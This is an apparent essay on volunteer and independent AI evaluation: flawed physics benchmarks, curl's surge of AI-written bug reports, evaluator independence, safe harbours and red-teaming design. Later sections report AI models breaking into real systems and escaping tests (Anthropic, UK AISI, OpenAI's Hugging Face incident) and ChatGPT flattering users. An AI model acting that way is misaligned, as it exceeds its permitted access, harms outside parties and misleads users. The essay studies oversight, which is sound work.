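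The rule that AI models had to fail each question probably made the problem worse, because the better a model is, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are really mistakes in the exam. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and a model answers 60% of the sound questions correctly. It fails 380 sound questions and, if it never gives the same wrong answer as the contributor, all 50 faulty ones. Faulty questions then make up 12% of those that pass the filter, up from 5%. If the model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, it fails only about 48 of them, and the faulty share rises to 51%.

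A later audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), fits this pattern. Physicists examined 98 of the exam's physics questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The audit attributed 86 of the failures to faulty questions or official answers, four to the marking and eight to the model. Removing the faulty questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

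This rise does not prove that the model could answer the questions the physicists removed. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would by itself raise its score from 47.3% of 202 questions to about 82% of the remaining 116. The higher score is right only if the physicists were right to reject those questions. They also did not check the physics questions that the model passed, where it might have received credit for matching a wrong official answer.

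Ansari and colleagues have stronger evidence from another physics test, CritPt. They did not have its official answers, so they worked out their own for 56 of its 70 problems. Before they corrected the wording of any problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those 56, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. Even if it had failed the other 14 problems, it would have scored 66% on the full test. Ansari and colleagues think most of the gap came from differences in marking.

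Marking can go wrong even when the official answer is correct. On a third test, a program marked the model's answer of P/(3√6) wrong because the official answer was written as √6P/18, although the two are equal. Across six physics tests, the auditors attributed only 19 of the 308 errors they classified to the model.

### Who can check the better expert?

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided one of these problems by keeping questions that AI could already solve. Physicists supplied 50 calculations from current research with unpublished answers. A leading specialist could typically do one in about a day. The answers were numbers that would be very hard to guess, so a program could mark them.

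OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, at first seemed to have made several mistakes. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the model's answer matched the corrected one each time. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. The only problem it missed, which no other model solved either, was to find an equation that produces a given curve.

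The model's disagreement gave the physicists a reason to look again, much as volunteers had exposed a professional's mistakes in Galaxy Zoo. Someone who could not have done a whole calculation correctly alone may still be able to find the faulty line in it when they have the right answer for comparison.

But if a physicist and a model make the same mistake, nobody investigates, which was also a weakness of the Serengeti answer key. This may have happened in TheoPhysEval, because some of the physicists used AI to help solve their own problems. Rechecking a random sample of the matching answers would help estimate how often it happens. Ideally, the person rechecking should work out the answer before seeing the model's, since a confident, well-written solution might persuade them that a correct official answer is wrong.

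A correct numerical answer does not guarantee correct reasoning either. *PHYRD* (2026), a test built from recent theoretical physics research, checks the steps as well as the answer. Models got many individual steps right, but calculation errors and missing arguments prevented complete solutions. A proof checker like the Busy Beaver group's would verify the reasoning even if the model were far better than the people running the test, but physicists have no equivalent for most of their arguments.

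Someone who knows the subject still has to settle many disputed answers, and such people are scarce. Ansari and colleagues had dozens of physicists available but left 14 of CritPt's 70 problems unchecked because they could not find enough specialists in the right fields.

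## What happens when AI writes the reports that volunteers must check?

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and most phones, cars and game consoles contain a copy. A team of seven checks reports of security flaws in it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on curl full-time, but some of the others may have only three hours a week to spare. Since 2024, people using AI have sent the team a flood of worthless reports, followed by a flood of good ones.

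In April 2019 the curl project began paying for reports of real security flaws, submitted through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty led to 87 confirmed flaws and cost a little over $100,000. For years, slightly more than 15% of reports were confirmed. At the start of 2024 Stenberg counted 415 reports, of which 64 were security flaws and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The rest were usually easy to dismiss.

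AI made bad reports much harder to recognise. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of a new kind of attack on curl, which included a fake log from a debugging tool and named a function that curl does not contain. Stenberg wasted a lot of time on it. That year the share of reports confirmed fell below 5%. Yet according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), only about 20% of submissions were obviously AI-written, so many of the other bad reports came from people working without AI or hiding their use of it.

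Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Bans did little because people could open new accounts. On 31 January 2026 curl ended the bounty and moved its reports to GitHub. GitHub lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. By late April the confirmation rate was back to 15–16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

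### Seven reports or twenty

If 15% of reports are real, a team reads about seven (1/0.15) for each real flaw. At 5%, it reads 20. In July 2025, three or four people looked at each curl report, each spending 30 minutes to three hours on it. The table assumes a total of 3.5 hours of work per report. It uses Stenberg's figures of about two reports a week for mid-2025 and one a day for May 2026, the latter from *The pressure* (2026).

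| | July 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmation rate | 5% | 15% |
| Real flaws a week | 0.1 | 1 |
| Hours of checking per real flaw | 70 | 23 |
| Hours of checking a week | 7 | 25 |

The team found three times as many flaws per hour of checking, but had to spend three and a half times as many hours. The true increase in hours was probably larger. According to the slides for Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), checking an issue takes hours or even days, and better reports take longer. A checker can quickly see that a function named in a report doesn't exist, but if the report correctly describes some odd behaviour, the checker has to work out whether an attacker could use it. For each real flaw, the team must also write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code and publish a warning to users.

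Better reports don't prevent a backlog either. If a team can handle five reports a week and seven arrive, the backlog grows by about 100 a year. On one day in May 2026, curl received 18 reports, as many as it had received over a two-month period two years earlier (*Daniel's week*, Stenberg's newsletter, 18 May 2026).

Finding possible flaws now costs far less than checking them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time. Contrast has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is correct if engineers cost about $72 an hour.

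The curl team took a break from security reports in July 2026. Stenberg said this was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and no emergency arose. In September a researcher at Anthropic used AI to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. If the report had come in July, it might have waited weeks. The October release fixed that flaw and 21 less severe ones, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Stenberg reports that by November the team had confirmed 81 flaws that year, almost as many as in nearly seven years of the bounty.

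curl had also signed up for Anthropic's free scanning service, which on 5 November sent 45 claimed security flaws in a single email. The team confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and rejected four, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The confirmation rate was only 11%, but 91% of the reports identified something worth fixing. The team had also recently become stricter about what counts as a minor security flaw, so the rate isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

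Eleven of those bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. According to SecurityWeek, many other organisations have complained that AI tools report flaws faster than the organisations can deal with them.

### Why did the reports get better?

The end of the bounty cannot explain most of the recovery. For every 100 reports that curl received in 2025, about five described real flaws. If ending the rewards had only driven away bad reports, a confirmation rate of 15% would have meant about 33 reports, five of them real. Instead the number of reports doubled to 200, of which about 30 were real. Removing a reward is unlikely to have caused that sixfold increase in real reports.

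Better AI tools are a more likely cause. OSnews quotes Stenberg as saying that, as of May 2025, he had not seen a single valid report made with AI's help. By December, AI tools had found all three flaws that curl was preparing to announce, although the bounty was still running and most submissions were still bad. The issues of *Daniel's week* for 13, 20 and 27 December 2025 list 27 HackerOne reports, only two of them confirmed. Skilled people could evidently already find real flaws with AI, and by spring many more people could. When Stenberg asked other open-source projects whether they had seen the same change, people from 27 of them said yes. His informal poll probably attracted people with something to report, but curl's decision about its own bounty could hardly have affected those projects.

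Ending the rewards may still have helped to get rid of invented reports. Submissions did fall in February, though curl had changed websites at the same time and some AI-written junk had already reached the new inbox (*Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026). But rewards don't always bring a flood of reports. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports but had no similar rise in 2025, according to HackerOne's figures. A flood can also happen without rewards. At one of Stenberg's talks, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty said its reports had risen by 600%.

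Google's experience suggests that better tools don't eliminate junk reports when reports can earn money. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. By then, curl's unpaid reports had been good for about six months. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two programmes cover different software and may attract different people. My best guess is that better tools produced the good reports and that ending the rewards helped keep the bad ones away.

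### What can a team do?

Dropping rewards is simple, but it reduced curl's workload only briefly and may deter professionals who need to be paid. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards for years, has also paused new submissions, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

Charging a fee would make people think before submitting if it were large enough relative to the reward. Under curl's bounty, a minor flaw earned $500, so someone with a 5% chance of being right could expect to make $25 per report, and a $10 fee would not have deterred them. One reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 and paying $20 for a real flaw, which is worthwhile only for people who are more than 50% sure. Stenberg has so far decided against fees because international payments and refunds are a nuisance and some people with real findings would not pay. A nurse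 who noticed a chatbot giving dangerous advice, for example, would probably not pay $10 to report it.

Teams can instead require a reproducer, a small program that triggers the reported flaw when the team runs it. This would have exposed the fake debugging log. curl has had no comparable trouble with proposed changes to its code, because about 200 automatic checks run before anyone has to read one. But a reproducer proves only that the behavior occurs, not that it is a security flaw, and AI now writes good reproducers. Anthropic's scanner supplied them with its 45 findings, and 40 of those were still not security flaws. Google began demanding stronger proof for parts of its open-source bounty in March 2026, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), but it still had to freeze submissions.

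From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It had received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Even a decade ago, its volunteer moderators read few papers in full. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the rate limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

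Telescoper (2026), a science blogger, points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so a large group of authors can take turns. Avasthi (2026) objects that even rejected papers count towards the limit, and that moderators' free time now determines how much science appears each month. The limit may stop some people from sending dozens of papers, but it doesn't cap the total, since any number of people can submit. It would work even less well for a volunteer group that let anyone open an account under a new name.

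curl is also trying to share the work. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help judge and fix them. Stenberg says that over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. The drawback is that attackers learn about these flaws before a fixed version is available.

AI could take over some of the triage too. It could run the reproducers and group duplicate reports, which have become common because many people use the same tools. Judging how serious a flaw is would be riskier to hand over. In May 2026 a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg recounts that the curl team spent several hours on them and agreed with one. An AI checker might also make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the report, just as two iNaturalist users can agree on a name only because the software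 suggested it.

Better tools won't remove the need for people to check their output. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, accept that AI-written contributions may improve but note that people must still review the extra volume (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). More paid staff would help, and Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to fund them, though he doesn't expect much to change.

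### Reports about AI systems

Volunteers who collect reports about chatbots should expect a similar flood. An AI agent can try thousands of prompts overnight and write a neat report about every bad reply. Checking these reports would be harder than checking those sent to curl, because chatbots' answers vary and no automatic test can determine whether a reply is harmful. At DEF CON in 2024, a panel of experts needed two days to check just 200 reports.

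curl's trouble separating bugs from security flaws would also have a counterpart. Thousands of accurate reports of one-off errors, such as a single invented court case, could bury the one that showed a systematic fault.

Companies may not want to do this sorting themselves. Google's bounty for its own AI products excludes jailbreaks, hidden instructions that hijack a model and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Those exclusions cover much of what volunteers have been finding.

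Checking a random sample would help with large batches. Suppose ten volunteers with three hours a week each receive 1,000 reports from one automated tool, and each report takes half an hour to check. Checking them all would take nearly 17 weeks. The group could check 50 chosen at random in less than a week, and if about 15% of the batch were real, it could estimate that share to within roughly ten percentage points. The group could then decide whether to check the rest or send the whole batch back for the sender to sort.

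Sampling is much worse at finding rare dangers. If ten of the 1,000 reports described a severe problem, a sample of 50 would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The group could ask the sender to put the most serious reports first, but curl's experience suggests that an AI tool would often get the order wrong.

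## How independent are volunteers of the companies whose AI they test?

Volunteers can criticise an AI company without risking their salaries, but they usually need an account with that company to test its product. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Most hobbyists meet the financial condition, but hardly any can meet the operational one, because the company can close their accounts.

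A tester's independence depends on at least five things: who chooses the questions, how much of the system the tester can examine, whether the tester may publish, who funds the work, and what protects the tester from retaliation by the company. The table rates four kinds of tester on each of these in typical cases, though individual contests and contracts vary.

| | Unpaid hobbyist | Contest entrant | Contracted evaluator | Government institute |
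|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | High | Low: organisers set the targets | Medium: agreed with the company | Medium: politicians set priorities |
| Access to the system | Low: public products | Low to medium: sometimes unreleased models | High, within agreed limits | High, if companies cooperate |
| Freedom to publish | High | Medium: depends on the rules | Medium: the company can often redact | Medium: some findings stay secret |
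| Independent money | High: own pocket | Medium: prizes, often from AI companies | Varies: company fees or donations | High: taxes |
| Protection from retaliation | Low | Medium: safe within the rules | Medium: the company can end access | High |

Evaluators with a contract don't always take the company's money. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, counts as a contracted evaluator because it works with Anthropic under agreed terms. But it took no payment for a recent eleven-week assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Hobbyists may be less independent than the table suggests. Some early chatbot testers hoped for a job in the industry, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Large tests also cost more than most hobbyists can afford. If each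 of the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's 2025 contest had cost ten cents, the total would have been $180,000.

Government institutes don't need a company's money, but they answer to politicians. Hobbyists can study whatever their own government neglects. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Singapore's government, by contrast, had just run an exercise on stereotypes.

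### What the company controls

In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films, even when his prompts did not name the films. Midjourney closed his account, and he lost further accounts that he opened to continue the work. Closing accounts can stop volunteers from testing, but they can still publish what they have already found, as Southen did with the images he had saved.

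A company's terms of service can discourage people from starting to test its AI. Some terms forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which, read broadly, would cover a lot of ordinary testing, as Longpre and Appel note in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. A nurse who wanted to ask a chatbot 200 questions about drug doses, ten times each, would need to collect 2,000 answers. Copying them by hand would take days, and a short script that could collect them overnight might break the terms.

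Companies also decide when a model changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which began to flatter users excessively, and three days later the company started to withdraw the update. Anyone who tried to reproduce a flattering answer in May would have been testing a different model. Programmers who pay for access can often choose a fixed version, but companies eventually retire those too. Open-weight models are easier to retest because volunteers can keep their own copies.

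### A promise not to sue

Longpre and Appel, summarising a 2025 paper whose 34 authors include affiliates of Google and Microsoft, argue that many researchers now don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer although other companies' models often have the same flaw. They want companies to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers unless evidence shows they broke published rules for research. Companies already make similar promises to people who look for security flaws in software. Longpre and Appel don't estimate how many reports legal worries have prevented, and some testers may stay silent because they don't know where to send a report.

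A promise not to sue would not have kept Southen's account open. Because such a promise does not prevent suspensions, Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024 that good-faith testers be protected from those too. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers.

Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise for AI research, which authorises good-faith testing, rules out legal action over it and relaxes terms that would forbid it. The promise binds only companies that adopt it. Other schemes offer testers protection in exchange for confidentiality. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single prompt to get past ChatGPT's safeguards on ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The company chose the participants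 and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it could protect people who misuse the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent can always claim to be testing it, and the company cannot tell whether that is true. This is a weak objection to a promise not to sue, because the promise doesn't oblige the company to answer dangerous questions, it lapses if the tester breaks the rules, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to worry about terms of service. But it is a serious objection to protecting accounts, because a criminal would use the account to keep trying. Checking testers in advance would reduce that risk, but it would also exclude anyone who needs to stay anonymous or whom the checkers have never heard of.

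One company's promise also cannot protect testers from everyone else. The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons run the blog Data Colada, where they examine suspicious research data. In June 2023 they published evidence of fabricated data in four papers co-written by the Harvard professor Francesca Gino. Gino denied fabricating anything and sued them and Harvard for at least $25 million. In September 2024 a judge dismissed the claims against the three bloggers, partly because they had shown readers the evidence behind their opinions. By then, supporters had donated more than $300,000 for their defence.

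Volunteers who test AI can protect themselves in the same way, by publishing the prompts and replies behind a claim. But the Data Colada bloggers were professors with many prominent supporters, and they still spent a year as defendants. A nurse or a pseudonymous hobbyist might well delete a true report after the first letter from a lawyer.

X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is closer than Gino's to what safe harbours are meant to prevent. The group had published reports about hate speech on the site, and X sued in July 2023, arguing among other things that the group had broken the site's terms of service by collecting posts automatically. In March 2024 a judge dismissed the case, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism, and X appealed. A safe harbour for data collection would have removed much of X's legal argument, whereas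 Gino's complaint was about what the bloggers had published.

### What outsiders cannot see

Full legal protection would not give a volunteer access to the company's internal evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed a fuller internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

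This was still a fairly limited check. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so they could judge its reasoning but not look for anything it omitted. Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto their review. To its credit, it used neither power, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. But reviewers who know a company can block publication may choose their words more carefully.

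Anthropic has since given up the veto. Under terms announced on 15 October, six METR staff have access comparable to an employee's and can publish without its approval, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff interviewed employees and studied internal data to assess how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep useful information from other AI developers.

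The internal material changed the picture somewhat. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, it put its best estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one important indicator implied 1.97. The numerical difference is small, but METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Readers have to take much of this on trust because they cannot inspect the evidence as they could a duplicated picture on PubPeer.

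Outside access can also make a company search its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Volunteers would not have known that the transcripts missed in July existed.

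Governments can get another kind of access that volunteers lack. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, so the incident was embarrassing for the institute as well as for Anthropic, but the institute still published a report. This is better evidence of independence than a statement of principles, though one case doesn't show that the institute would always publish.

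### Access at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later OpenAI said outsiders could assess its models during training rather than only before release. Earlier access matters because a company may find it easier to change a model's training than to delay a finished product. But OpenAI named no partners, set no terms, and said only that evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). OpenAI's published principles would also give companies time to fix problems before evaluators disclosed them, and let companies request redactions (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026).

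Around the end of that month, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

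OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the researchers' accounts. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

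In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations, and the researchers have an obvious interest in being believed. If Wang's account is accurate, the company did not give all three the same reason. The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

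The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

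Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but considers it a retreat from the original promise. That assessment seems fair, though the programme still gives the assessors unreleased models and training records that no volunteer could get.

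Some critics doubt that any evaluator who works inside a company can restrain it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and that the two organisations' staff are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October review is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because METR published an unflattering judgement that Anthropic could have blocked. But Gyges is right that METR lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor.

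Volunteers from many countries and professions are less likely to share a social circle with the developers. They could also check one another's published results, though they could not check METR's claims about redacted evidence.

### Who benefits from unpaid testing?

Companies benefit from independent volunteers partly because the volunteers are unpaid. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compare red-teaming with content moderation, the work of removing disturbing posts from social media. Technology companies relied on moderators for years before the public learned much about the moderators' pay or health. AI companies sometimes reward outside experts with prestige, free use of their models or the chance of a job instead of money, while safer products help the companies win customers. Gillespie and colleagues add that asking members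 of marginalised groups to test for prejudice against themselves can become exploitative.

The work can also be upsetting. To find out whether a chatbot would help a trafficker or a terrorist, a tester may have to imagine being one and then read the answers. Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress of having acted against one's own values, even for a good reason. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event had therapists available, and when nobody used them, took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may need help and not ask for it.

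Little direct evidence shows how common such harm is. The essay reports no new study, and much of its argument relies on research about moderators, who may look at disturbing material all day. Someone who spends an afternoon tricking a chatbot into revealing a film's plot sees nothing like that material. Most of the early testers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed tested for enjoyment or out of curiosity, though people who found the work distressing had probably quit before the interviews.

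Organisers can warn testers about disturbing material, encourage breaks and let them choose or refuse topics. A hobbyist working alone has no organiser but can stop at any time, which an employee may not be able to do. One advantage of a community over a crowd is that its members can support each other. Gillespie and colleagues think informal groups of red-teamers can do this for members who don't want to describe what they have seen to their families.

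Automation could spare people from writing the worst prompts and reading the worst replies. Gillespie and colleagues object that it may also hide the people who still have to judge difficult cases, and divert money from looking after them. The curl project has already had a similar problem, with AI tools that find flaws leaving its volunteers more reports to check.

Paying volunteers would partly address the complaint about unfairness, but they would lose some of their independence if the money came from the company whose AI they test. Professional evaluators face the same problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Constantin reports that Anthropic said the money for evaluation should come from a shared fund or from governments, but that neither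 source existed yet.

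## How should a volunteer evaluation of AI be designed?

Independence from AI companies does not make volunteers' work reliable. In the most dependable volunteer communities, claims take little work to check, checkers have something to inspect, and members share a standard of evidence and keep a lasting public record. AI testing meets these conditions for only some subjects.

### Where AI testing differs

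A chatbot tester can save a whole conversation, which is better evidence than most birdwatchers get. A checker can also put the same question to the chatbot again, but the answer may be different. Suppose a chatbot answers a question dangerously 10% of the time. A checker who asks once will miss the problem 90% of the time, and one who asks ten times will still miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A few failed attempts to reproduce a report are therefore weak evidence against it. Once the company has replaced the model, checkers can still judge whether the saved answer was bad, but not how often the chatbot gave it.

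Agreeing on a standard of evidence is harder too. Birdwatchers may argue about a goose, but its species doesn't depend on what they decide. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate collections of test prompts. They argue that testers partly define harm through their choice of prompts, categories and measures. One well-known collection defines an answer as harmful if it breaks the model's safety rules, while another relies on people's judgments of harm. The argument is more convincing for insults than for medicine, since ten times the safe dose of a heart drug is dangerous under any sensible definition.

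Some findings, such as a way to get weapon-making instructions from an AI, are also too dangerous to publish for open checking. This makes weapons the worst subject for volunteers to test, since they cannot check the answers safely either. They are best placed to test subjects with written references and little risk of misuse, such as common medicines, tenants' rights or local history.

### Who chooses the questions?

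People affected by an AI system can make a study of it more accurate as well as fairer, according to Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs HRDAG, which worked on the Chicago police complaints. They identify five parts of a study that the public can improve, which HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* illustrates:

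- Equipoise: people who disagree about a system commit to a shared test and agree to accept the result.
- Measurement: the public helps researchers measure the right thing. Health spending, for example, is a poor measure of health, because it also falls when sick people stop going to the doctor.
- Explanation: people help work out why a system produced a particular result.
- Inference: people help correct biased predictions. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union studied a tool in Pennsylvania that unfairly labelled certain families "high risk".
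- Interpretation: affected communities help decide what the findings mean.

For a chatbot, the choice of what to measure probably matters most. A company might count a reply as safe because it ends with advice to see a doctor, but a patient who cannot get an appointment would disagree. Medical researchers face the same choice when they define a trial's estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. *Starting a conversation about estimands with public partners involved in clinical trials* reports that its group unanimously supported including members of the public in discussions about estimands. This shows that people want a say, but it does not show that including them improves trials.

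*DisaBench* (2026) offers more direct evidence that affected people notice different problems. It combined red-teaming with five workshops for more than 100 disabled people. Some of the problems they identified required knowledge of disability to recognise, such as a model giving worse answers once a user mentioned being disabled.

Scientists commonly object that participatory studies are subjective, unreliable, hard to generalise from and difficult to run. Matias and Price answer with earlier research and case studies, including their own projects. These show that public involvement can expose errors specialists missed, but they don't show how often this happens or whether spending the same money another way would have found more errors.

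Kennedy and colleagues want public bodies and companies to organise the testing together. AI labs employ most of the people who can test models at scale, while firms that build products on those models may assume the models are safe. Kennedy and colleagues call this a "responsibility gap". At their second American exercise, the top scorers from the first exercise examined office software submitted by its owners and assessed whether a government list of AI risks was useful for this testing.

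This model could give small firms testing that they couldn't arrange themselves. But firms chose whether to apply, so one that expected embarrassing results could stay away. Picking testers by their scores also favours people who are good at contests, so a pharmacist who found one serious error might not qualify.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They object that companies usually invite the public to test systems only after building them, and they want the public involved earlier. They also want red-teamers to examine the organisation behind a model, not just the model's replies. Volunteers would need the company's cooperation to do this, but a group testing a finished product can at least ask why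 the company built it and who was supposed to benefit.

Public tests can also help people decide what they want from AI. Some scholars call the temporary groups that form around such tests "experimental publics". They distinguish feedback that helps a company improve its product from discussion that helps the public oversee it. Singh and colleagues describe an event in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma, that combined red-teaming with discussion of how AI might be used in Black life. Volunteers who test a medical chatbot might conclude that a clinic should not use it to decide who sees a doctor, however few mistakes it makes. A list of flaws would not include that conclusion, so organisers should end with a discussion and publish the disagreements.

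### One report for several companies

Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to fill in a separate form for each. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. Their forms have between seven and 53 questions. Most ask for the model's name but not its exact version or whether the person used it through a website, an app or another company's product. Developers told the researchers they need those details to fix a flaw.

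FLARE-AI is a shared form for reporting AI flaws that Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions follow. They must complete only six fields but can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report or send it to several developers, government agencies and public databases at once.

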